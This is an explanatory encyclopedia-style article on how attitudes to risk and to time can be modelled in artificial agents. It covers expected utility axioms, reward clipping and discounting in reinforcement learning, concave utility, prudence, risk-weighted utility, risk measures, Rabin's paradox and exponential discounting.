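# Risk Aversion and Time Preference in Artificial Agents

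## What does it mean for an artificial agent to have an attitude to risk or to time?

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as one that controls a robot arm, plays a video game or makes purchases for someone. The results of its actions are usually uncertain, and they arrive at different times. Its attitude to risk is the pattern in how it trades safe results against uncertain ones, and its attitude to time is the pattern in how it trades sooner results against later ones. Economists and philosophers developed the theory of both attitudes for people, and computer scientists adopted much of it.

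The word "attitude" need not imply a mental life. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The economists' reading is enough to start with for machines, so an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second.

### States, actions and rewards

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent's situation as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and selects an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. In one example, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery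 runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

Attitudes to risk and to time both already matter here. Searching on a low battery could yield more cans, but the robot might run out of power and need rescuing. Recharging earns nothing now but makes later searching safer.

Such a loop is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects those probabilities. A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards. In a task that never ends, this sum can be infinite, so designers usually discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it comes after the first. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts,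 and the chapter calls such an agent "myopic". Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which an agent changes its policy through trial and error to raise its expected return.

Two policies with the same average return count as equally good under the standard objective, because it depends only on expected return. This holds even if one policy earns a steady income and the other swings between large gains and large losses. A designer who adopts this objective is therefore taking a position on risk, as well as one on time through the choice of γ.

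### Lotteries and expected utility

In the theory of choice under risk, a lottery, or gamble, is an option whose possible outcomes have stated probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number for how strongly the agent favours it. The expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities: EU(L) = Σ pₖ · u(Oₖ), where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ and u(Oₖ) is its utility.

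The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the standard way to derive such numbers with a choice of holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until the lottery seems exactly as good as Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75.

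The method assumes that people value a lottery by its expected utility. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption by proving that an agent's preferences among lotteries match a ranking by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. People's preferences may not be complete. Someone might be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, for example. Completeness is more or less automatic for a machine that has to output some action and whose preferences observers infer from its actions.

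Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence of it is the "money pump". An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B and B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It then has A again but less money, and the same trades can be repeated.

Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. It follows that however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, many people who feel they would not accept any chance of death to gain $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

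The independence axiom has caused the most trouble. It requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C at the same odds. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two identically weighted coins. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever weighting the coins share.

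In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate the independence axiom, plausible as it seems. Offered either $2,400 for certain or a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain money. Now remove a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options. This leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people choose the larger prize. The axiom rules out this switch because both options changed in the same way, and no utility function can represent both choices. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people are mistaken or the axiom is wrong.

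The theorem fixes utility only up to scale and starting point. In the holiday example, one could instead give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5. Bangkok would then have to get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one, plus 1, and every choice among lotteries stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A utility of 0.75 therefore means nothing by itself. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between an agent's utilities are meaningful, so nobody can compare one agent's utilities with another's without further assumptions.

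A reward function is more specific than a utility function because it assigns a number to each step. Bowling and colleagues showed that, given the four axioms, one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but calculating it may require the agent's whole history. For instance, an agent for whom each further dollar matters less would need to keep track of how many dollars it already has. They also showed that for the reward to depend on the latest step alone, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, about time. Adding the same step to the start of two possible histories must change the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount. If it equals 1 and the two histories are equally likely, the agent does not mind which one the step delays.

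*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes such a reward function has committed the goal to all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Designers can easily skip this question because writing a reward function feels like describing a task rather than taking a position in decision theory.

### Two choices

A choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing tests an agent's attitude to risk separately from its attitude to time, because neither option involves a delay. Its attitude to time can be tested with a choice between $1 at one time step and $1.10 a step later, since both amounts are certain.

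A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its expected amount. The coin flip is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50, which is more than $40, so the agent flips the coin. A perfectly patient agent gives a dollar the same weight whenever it arrives, so it waits for the $1.10.

An agent can satisfy all four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and still take the $40 instead of flipping the coin. Risk neutrality about money is the special case in which utility is linear in dollars. An agent whose utility rises more slowly as the sums grow will take the $40 whenever going from $0 to $40 adds more than half as much utility as going from $0 to $100.

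Picking one option in each choice also reveals more about the agent than picking the other. An agent that takes the $40 must be risk-averse, since it gives up a higher expected amount for certainty. An agent that flips the coin might be risk-neutral, risk-seeking, or only mildly risk-averse. Likewise, taking the early $1 shows that an agent is impatient, but an agent that waits for the $1.10 may still be slightly impatient.

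### The objective, the training and the behaviour

An attitude to risk or time can be a property of the objective the designer writes, the training set-up, or the agent's resulting behaviour. These three attitudes can differ even in the choice between $40 and the coin flip.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to earn as many dollars as possible on average. This written objective is risk-neutral, and the coin flip is the better choice under it. But if the training code "clips" rewards so that every win counts as 1, whatever its size, the sure $40 is worth 1. The coin flip is worth only 0.5 on average, because it pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Training on these rewards steers the agent to the $40, and an observer would call the agent risk-averse, although the designer did not intend this.

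Reward clipping is an ordinary engineering technique. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a system that learned to play seven video games with the same settings. Because scores differ so much between games, its designers set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training, then evaluated the system on the unmodified games. They acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost is worth at least 100 points and a pellet 25, a difference that clipping erases. According to Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent trained on clipped rewards learns to maximise how often it scores instead of how much if every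 reward in the game is larger than 1.

The same mismatch can arise with time preference. Suppose the designer values all dollars equally, whenever they arrive, but trains the agent with a discount factor of 0.9. In training, $1.10 one step later is then worth only $0.99, so the agent learns to take $1 now. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, observes that it is standard practice with the Atari games to train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted totals. Castro recommends that papers state both discount factors, because the best policy under one may not be the best under the other.

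Developers accept the mismatch for a practical reason, which is that a shorter horizon makes learning easier. Hessel and colleagues note that agents trained with a discount often score better even on the undiscounted total. A discount factor in the training code is therefore poor evidence of how much the developer cares about the future.

An agent's behaviour can also depart from its objective when the rewards are unchanged. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) study a learner that chooses between two levers. One always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner uses a common method called ε-greedy. It records the average reward from each lever, usually pulls the one with the better average, and occasionally pulls one at random. The levers have the same expected reward, so a risk-neutral agent would use both equally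 often in the long run. Haupt and Narayanan prove that if the random pulls become ever rarer, but not too quickly, the probability of choosing the safe lever approaches 1.

The cause is that the learner collects data unevenly. After bad luck with the risky lever, its average looks poor, so the learner mostly avoids it and gathers little evidence that could correct the estimate. For example, a learner whose first coin flip wins nothing has an average of $0 for the coin and will take the $40 until a random choice sends it back to the coin. After good luck, the learner keeps pulling the risky lever, and the inflated average soon comes down. Haupt and Narayanan find the same tendency, for a time, even when the risky option is better. Risk neutrality returns, with no change to the objective, if the algorithm gives extra weight to payoffs from levers it was unlikely to pull or adds a bonus to the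 estimates for levers it has seldom tried.

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a milder case. Five neural-network agents, with settings ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, were trained to choose between a certain and a risky payoff. Their choices mostly matched their settings, but the agent with the neutral setting was slightly risk-averse. A result from one agent on one kind of task is weak evidence of a general tendency, but it shows that a neutral setting does not guarantee neutral choices.

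In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) hopes that AI systems may resemble the perfectly rational agent of economics more closely than people do. They may do so in the objectives their designers write down, but these findings suggest that their behavior can differ. Someone who watches an agent take the $40 cannot tell from that choice alone whether the designer wanted caution, the training code clipped the rewards, or the learner had an unlucky start. Each would call for a different repair.

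Even the written objective is hard to identify for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next word in very large quantities of text, a stage called pre-training (*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, 2026). Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples to fit it to a task or a style of response (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Developers commonly add reinforcement learning. In the version that *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) outlines, people rank the model's outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to imitate the rankings, and its scores serve as the reward. The state is the user's message, and the action is the model's response.

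No one has to decide at any stage during training how a language model should weigh $40 against a coin flip. A model that recommends the $40 may be reproducing what people have written about gambling, following examples in its fine-tuning data, or giving the kind of careful answer that human raters tended to rank highly. Predicting the next word is not in itself an attitude to money, so it is natural to start with the model's behaviour, and whatever attitude training produced has to be inferred from it.

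## How can aversion to risk be written into an agent's preferences?

An agent that takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing gives up $10 in expected winnings. A designer can produce this behaviour in three ways. The utility function can assign less value to each additional dollar than to the one before. The agent can give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Or it can score the whole distribution of outcomes with a rule based mainly on the worst ones.

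Each of these methods gives a gamble a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected amount minus the certainty equivalent, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most income an agent would give up to avoid the risk. If an agent values the coin flip at $38, its risk premium is $12.

### Concave utility

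A utility function is concave if its slope falls as wealth rises. Daniel Bernoulli linked this shape to caution in 1738. According to *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989), economists had no good measure of how cautious a given curve makes an agent until John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow supplied one in the 1960s.

To derive it, take an agent with wealth w and a small gamble that adds a random amount ε, with mean zero and variance σ². The risk premium π is the sure loss that is exactly as bad as the gamble:

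u(w − π) = E[u(w + ε)]

For a small gamble, the left side is close to u(w) − π·u'(w), where u' is the slope of the utility function. The right side is close to u(w) + ½σ²·u''(w), where u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Equating the two gives

π ≈ ½σ² · (−u''(w)/u'(w))

Here σ² describes the gamble, and the ratio −u''/u', called the Arrow–Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion, describes the agent. The value of u'' alone depends on the arbitrary scale of utility, and dividing by u' cancels that scale. Pratt proved that an agent with a higher ratio at every level of wealth demands a higher premium for every gamble, including large ones.

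The utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) gives an agent constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Its slope is αe^(−αw), and the slope changes at the rate −α²e^(−αw), so the agent's absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), is α at every level of wealth w. Logarithmic utility, u(w) = log w, has slope 1/w and absolute risk aversion 1/w, so the agent's absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer.

For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, the coin flip has an expected utility of ½(1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.316. A sure $38 has the same utility, so the agent takes the $40. Its wealth makes no difference, because existing wealth multiplies e^(−αw) by the same factor on both sides of the comparison.

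Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility can take a sure $40 or flip a fair coin that pays $100 or nothing. If the agent has $100, flipping leaves it with either $100 or $200. The equivalent sure wealth is the square root of 100 × 200, about $141, so the flip is worth about $41 and the agent flips. If it has only $10, the equivalent sure wealth is the square root of 10 × 110, about $33, so the flip is worth about $23 and the agent takes the $40. Its choice changes at a wealth of exactly $80, where the flip is worth $40.

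Kimball reports that almost all economists consider falling absolute risk aversion reasonable for people, who tend to hold more risky investments as they grow richer. A designer may not want this in an artificial agent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) as a training target and counts it as an advantage that a CARA agent does not become more willing to gamble as it accumulates wealth.

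CARA utility also has an upper limit of 1, which the agent never reaches however much money it has. If the agent starts with nothing, a coin flip for any prize therefore has an expected utility below one half. With α = 0.01, the flip is never worth more than about $69 to the agent. The same agent would take a sure $40 over a 32% chance of any prize, however large.

### Saving against a risky income

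An agent dislikes risk when its utility function is concave, but how it prepares for a risk it cannot avoid depends on a different feature of the function.

Suppose an agent has $100 now and will receive some income y next period. There is no interest, and the agent does not discount the future. It chooses its savings s to maximise u(100 − s) + E[u(y + s)], and the best choice makes a dollar equally useful in both periods:

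u'(100 − s) = E[u'(y + s)]

If y is a sure $50, any agent with concave utility saves $25 and spends $75 in each period. If y is instead a coin flip for $100 or nothing and the agent still saves $25, it will spend either $125 or $25 next period. For the CARA agent with α = 0.01, an extra dollar then adds about 13% more utility on average next period than now, because the gain in its value after a bad flip is larger than the drop after a good one. The agent therefore saves more, about $31. A logarithmic agent saves about $39.

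An agent with quadratic utility, such as u(c) = c − c²/400, saves $25 whether it faces the coin flip or receives a sure $50. The slope of this function falls in a straight line, so the bad flip raises the value of an extra dollar by exactly as much as the good flip lowers it, leaving the average unchanged. The agent is still risk-averse, since its utility is concave, and would pay to get rid of the gamble.

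Economists knew by 1970 that such precautionary saving requires the slope of utility, u', to be convex, which means that the third derivative, u''', is positive. Kimball named this property "prudence" and measured it by −u'''/u''. This is the Arrow–Pratt ratio with −u' in place of u, so Kimball could apply theorems about risk aversion to saving with almost no changes. Kimball chose the term to suggest a readiness "to prepare and forearm oneself", whereas risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty. This differs from prudence in ethics, which is due concern for one's own good over a whole life.

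For a CARA agent, prudence and risk aversion both equal α. It saves as if its risky income were a sure $38, the certainty equivalent of the flip, so it sets aside $31, half the gap between $100 and $38. For a logarithmic agent, prudence is 2/w, twice its risk aversion. Kimball shows that prudence exceeds risk aversion whenever absolute risk aversion falls with wealth.

Prudence does not guarantee extra saving against every kind of risk. *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* (Janiak and Rojas King, 2024) shows that uncertainty about prices can be an exception. With logarithmic utility, the utility of spending m dollars at price level P is log m − log P. Saving cannot affect the separate price term, so uncertainty about prices gives a prudent agent no reason to save more.

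### Weighting the probabilities

Expected utility theory uses a single curve to represent both how much an agent values more of a good and how it feels about risk, though these seem to be different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both choose one cup over a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but will not give up a guaranteed cup without a very large possible gain. An expected-utility model has to give both drinkers the same concave curve.

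The Allais paradox, introduced in the previous section, is a harder problem because no utility curve fits the preferences involved. In the encyclopedia's version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

Let the utility of $0 be zero, and let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅. The second requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁, which contradicts the first.

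Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses: abandon expected utility, call the preferences irrational, or describe the options differently. A new description might distinguish "$0" from "$0 and regret at having passed up a sure million", so that the two preferences no longer conflict. But if a theorist may split outcomes whenever choices look inconsistent, expected utility theory will not rule out any pattern of choice.

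In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed an alternative to expected utility, the first of the theories now called rank-dependent. For a gamble with two outcomes, his theory gives the better one a weight w(p) in place of its probability p, and the worse one a weight of 1 − w(p). An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak generalised Quiggin's formula as risk-weighted expected utility. She defended it as an account of how a rational agent may choose, whereas many economists had wanted only to describe how people do choose.

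Buchak's formula sorts the outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(chance of at least xᵢ) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n

The formula counts the utility of the worst outcome in full, because the agent is sure of getting at least that much. It multiplies each further gain in utility by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well and r is the agent's risk function. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², gains that are less than certain get less weight than they would in ordinary expected utility.

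Suppose an agent has r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. The coin flip guarantees $0 and offers a 50% chance of $100 more. The agent weights that improvement by 0.5², or 0.25, so it values the flip at $25. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies the same function to a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. The expected gain is $50, but the risk-weighted value is −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25, so the agent declines.

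This risk function also permits the Allais preferences. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is worth 1, and the alternative gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990. In the other pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.012. The function produces both preferences because the weight added by an extra percentage point depends on the starting probability. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 to the weight, over nine times as much as going from 10% to 11%.

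However, such an agent violates the independence axiom. The encyclopedia lists several consequences that critics hold against these theories. For instance, an agent may turn down free information or depart from its own plan as events unfold.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe a rival formula, Bottomley and Williamson's weighted-linear utility, which attaches the extra weight to the outcomes themselves. An outcome of x dollars might get a weight of 1/(1 + x^¼), which is 1 for $0 and about 0.24 for $100. With these weights, the coin flip is worth about $19. Defenders of the formula point out that an agent using it, unlike one using Buchak's, never minds randomising between two options it likes equally.

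### Risk measures

A risk measure scores a distribution of outcomes with a single number. Two are common in work on artificial agents, and both are closely related to the formulas above. Here they apply to gains, so a high score is good, unlike in finance, where they usually apply to losses.

Conditional value at risk is the average outcome in the worst part of the distribution. The designer chooses how large that part is. For the coin flip, the worst 75% consists of the 50% chance of nothing and half of the 50% chance of $100, which averages 25/75 × $100, or about $33. The flip is worth nothing if the designer chooses the worst 50% or less, and the full $50 at 100%. An agent takes the sure $40 if the designer chooses less than about 83%.

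The older measure, value at risk, reports only the outcome at the cut-off for the worst cases. At a setting of 5%, it gives the same result for a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, because both losses lie beyond the cut-off. Conditional value at risk averages the worst 5% of outcomes, so it gives −$200 for the first and −$200,000 for the second. However, it ignores outcomes above the cut-off. An agent that considers only the worst 10% gives the same score of zero to a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing and one that pays $1 million or nothing.

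Conditional value at risk is a rank-dependent rule. The 75% version is Buchak's formula with linear utility and a risk function that is 0 for probabilities up to 25% and then rises linearly to 1.

The entropic risk measure of a random gain X is

−(1/α) · log E[e^(−αX)]

This is the same as the CARA certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent c satisfies 1 − e^(−αc) = E[1 − e^(−αX)], and solving for c gives the entropic formula. With α = 0.01, the coin flip scores $38, as before. The score approaches the expected $50 as α shrinks towards zero, and the worst outcome, $0, as α grows. For small α, the score is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance, which is the Arrow–Pratt approximation.

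The entropic score is named after relative entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose we replace the true odds with worse ones, take the expected gain under the new odds, and add a penalty of 1/α times the relative entropy between the new odds and the true ones. The entropic score is the lowest total we can get this way. For the coin flip, the total is lowest when the chance of winning is cut to about 27%, which gives an expected gain of $27 and a penalty of $11. A CARA agent thus chooses as though the odds might be worse than stated, and α determines how much worse.

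The rules differ most when the stakes change. The table gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between nothing and three different prizes.

| Rule | Prize of $1 | Prize of $100 | Prize of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA utility or entropic measure, α = 0.01 | $0.499 | $38 | $69 |
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of $100 | $0.499 | $41 | $905 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p², linear utility | $0.25 | $25 | $2,500 |
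| Conditional value at risk, worst 75% | $0.33 | $33 | $3,333 |

### Small gambles and large ones

An agent with either of the concave utility functions in the table is almost risk-neutral about the $1 flip. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, and Arrow showed that an expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will always accept a small enough stake in a favourable bet. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, argues that this near-neutrality extends to stakes of hundreds or even thousands of dollars. A utility function concave enough to make an agent visibly cautious at that scale would also make it absurdly cautious about larger sums.

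Suppose an agent with concave utility refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11, however rich it is. Many people would refuse this bet. Call the utility the agent would lose with the $10 one unit. The refusal means that gaining $11 is worth at most one unit. Because utility is concave, the last $10 of that $11 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit. The agent would refuse the bet again after gaining the $11, so the next $11 is also worth at most 10/11 of a unit. Each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it, so no prize, however large, can be worth more than 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

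By the same reasoning, each time the agent becomes $20 poorer, the utility it would lose with another $10 grows by a factor of at least 1.1. Losing $100 therefore reduces its utility by at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or 12.2 units. The agent must refuse any 50–50 bet in which it could lose $100, even if the prize is infinite.

The CARA agent with α = 0.01 is an example, since it narrowly refuses the $10/$11 bet. Rabin's theorem covers every concave utility function, and it doesn't require the agent to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone who turns down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 must, at a wealth of $340,000, also turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

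Rabin concludes that aversion to modest risks has nothing to do with the diminishing value of wealth, and suggests loss aversion as the explanation. A loss-averse agent judges outcomes as changes from a reference point, usually its present position, and gives losses more weight than gains. If it gives losses twice the weight of gains, it will refuse a coin flip to win $11 or lose $10, but accept one to lose $100 or win anything over $200.

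Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, accepts Rabin's arithmetic but denies that it refutes expected utility. Rabin's argument assumes that the prizes are final levels of wealth, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify what the prizes are, so an economist can define them as gains and losses instead. Rubinstein admits that preferences defined this way can conflict. An agent with $1,000 might refuse the $10/$11 bet, while an agent starting from nothing might prefer an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000. If the second agent is given the $1,000 first and then offered the bet, its two preferences conflict.

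Weighting the probabilities also avoids the problem. An agent with linear utility refuses the $10/$11 bet if it gives the gain a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476. With r(p) = p², the weight for a 50% chance is 0.25, and the agent will still risk $100 for any prize above $300. Researchers have often measured weights below 0.476 in people, so the explanation is plausible in theory.

Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*. They measured the probability that each participant treated as an even chance (63% in one illustration), then offered that person the $10/$11 bet, in euros, with that probability of winning. This cancels the effect of probability weighting. They found that loss aversion alone caused the paradox, with no contribution from probability weighting or curved utility. This is good evidence about why people refuse small bets, but it is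 no argument for copying loss aversion into a machine, because choices that depend on a reference point can change with the wording. In the classic demonstration, cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, 72% of people chose the safe programme against an epidemic when outcomes were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the risky one when they were described as deaths.

A more recent reply, Whitmeyer's *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024), lets the agent form its own beliefs about its chance of winning. Refusing to risk $10 for $11 may then show only that the agent doubts its chances. Whitmeyer proves that this refusal commits the agent to refusing only bets on the same event that risk at least as much and have no better ratio of gain to loss. It must refuse to risk $100 for $110, but it may accept the same risk for $111. The proof is sound, but an agent that believes a fair coin is fair is still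 subject to Rabin's theorem.

Given the theorem, a designer who uses concave utility over total wealth has to choose between a low α and a high one. A low α avoids absurd refusals at ordinary stakes. Forethought calculates that an agent with α = 0.000001 is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. A high α makes an agent noticeably cautious over $100 and extremely cautious over very large sums. That may be absurd in a person, but Forethought does not think the risk attitudes of AI systems have to seem sensible to people.

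### What does utility measure?

Rabin's argument assumes that concave utility reflects how much the agent values money, which has long been disputed. For Bernoulli, utility was the value an outcome has for the person, and people are cautious because a second million benefits them less than the first. Economists such as Milton Friedman replied that a utility function only represents choices. On this view, calling the function concave describes the agent's avoidance of gambles but doesn't explain it.

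On Bernoulli's reading, it is reasonable to be cautious about money but not about value itself. John Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, uses the name "Bernoulli's Hypothesis" for the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected good. Clatterbuck and colleagues show how demanding this is with two coin flips whose outcomes are measured in utility. The first wins 10 or loses 1, and the second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility must be indifferent between them. Diminishing value cannot justify preferring the smaller flip, because it is already included in the utilities.

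If utility only represents choices, this difficulty disappears, because an agent that avoids the larger flip has different utilities from the ones stated. But then the theory cannot distinguish between agents that seem to make the same choices for different reasons. In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who will not exchange one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst infers that the gambler dislikes risk. The gambler answers that extra copies are nearly worthless and that risk has nothing to do with it.

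Stefánsson and Bradley raise three objections to treating utility as a mere representation of an agent's choices. First, people want to explain a choice by saying that the option had the highest expected utility, but this explains nothing if utilities only summarize choices. Second, advisers who use expected utility theory to recommend a policy need utilities that exist before the choice. Third, an account of how an agent reasons has to distinguish its reasons from one another. They propose letting the agent have desires about chances as well as outcomes, so that wanting to avoid a 50% chance of loss is a desire like any other.

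Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that even ordinary expected utility has room for both attitudes. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, whose value simply adds to that of money. Trading money against the yardstick with no risk involved reveals a function f, the value of money under certainty. The agent's utility is then g(f(m)), where the curve g is its attitude to risk in value. If the amount of yardstick the agent holds is to have no effect on its choices among money gambles, g must be either a straight line or a CARA function, for the same reason that a CARA agent ignores its wealth. The Arrow–Pratt measure divides accordingly:

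−u''/u' = α·f'(m) − f''(m)/f'(m)

The first term comes from dislike of risk, and the second from the diminishing value of money. An agent that values every dollar equally and has α = 0.01 in g values the coin flip at $38. An agent that is neutral about risk in value, but for which the value of money follows the curve 1 − e^(−0.01m), also values it at $38. The two agents make the same choice in every gamble over money, and only riskless trades against the yardstick would show the difference between them.

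Anyone who doubts that money has a value apart from choices under risk can reject this measure of value, as Alaoui and Penta acknowledge. For those who accept it, their result shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow aversion to risk in value. The further claim that utility and value are the same thing is what rules it out. The axioms still rule out the Allais preferences.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend keeping risk attitude and utility separate in AI agents, even where a single curve could reproduce the same choices. Their example is two diners who both avoid a popular restaurant that takes no reservations. One loves the food but will not risk missing dinner, and the other dislikes the food. A guaranteed table would change the first diner's choice but not the second's, so an assistant booking for them needs to know why each avoids the restaurant.

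## How can impatience be written into an agent's preferences?

An agent that can take $1 now or $1.10 one step later has to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Designers usually handle this with a discount function D(t), the weight the agent gives to a reward that arrives t steps from now. The agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard version in 1937. If cₜ is what a person consumes t periods from now, the person's total utility is

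U = u(c₀) + D(1)·u(c₁) + D(2)·u(c₂) + …, where D(t) = 1/(1 + ρ)^t

The discount rate ρ works like an interest rate. If γ = 1/(1 + ρ), the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is the exponential discounting used in reinforcement learning. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11% per step.

Earlier economists had given many reasons why people favour the present. In 1834 John Rae named the uncertainty of life and the excitement of an immediate pleasure, among others. Samuelson's model represents all such motives with a single discount rate, ρ. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue recount in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind, and denied that the sum had any connection with welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, to describe behaviour and to judge public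 policies.

### Stationarity

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived Samuelson's formula from axioms. The central one, stationarity, applies to any two streams of outcomes that begin with the same outcome. Dropping that outcome from both streams and moving everything else one period earlier must not change the agent's preference between them.

To be consistent over time, an agent that prefers $1.10 in eleven steps to $1 in ten must also wait one more step for the $1.10 when the $1 is available immediately. For this to hold whatever the amounts, each further step of delay must reduce a reward's weight by the same ratio, which happens only with exponential weights.

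Koopmans also assumed that what happens in one period cannot affect preferences about another, so someone's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight cannot depend on where they ate last night. Samuelson and Koopmans both admitted this was unrealistic. Adding up the utilities of separate periods also rules out preferring a steady life to one of ups and downs with the same total discounted utility. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans only wanted to show that certain conditions logically imply impatience, but his proof made the model seem more legitimate than he had claimed.

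An agent can also prefer $1 now to $1.10 later without discounting at all. Suppose its utility is logarithmic, and it will spend $100 in this period and $200 in the next. An extra dollar now adds about twice as much utility as an extra dollar later, so $1.10 is not enough to make it wait. In 1930, Irving Fisher separated this effect from pure time preference by measuring time preference where consumption is equal in both periods. The effect disappears if the agent values an extra dollar the same regardless of how much it spends.

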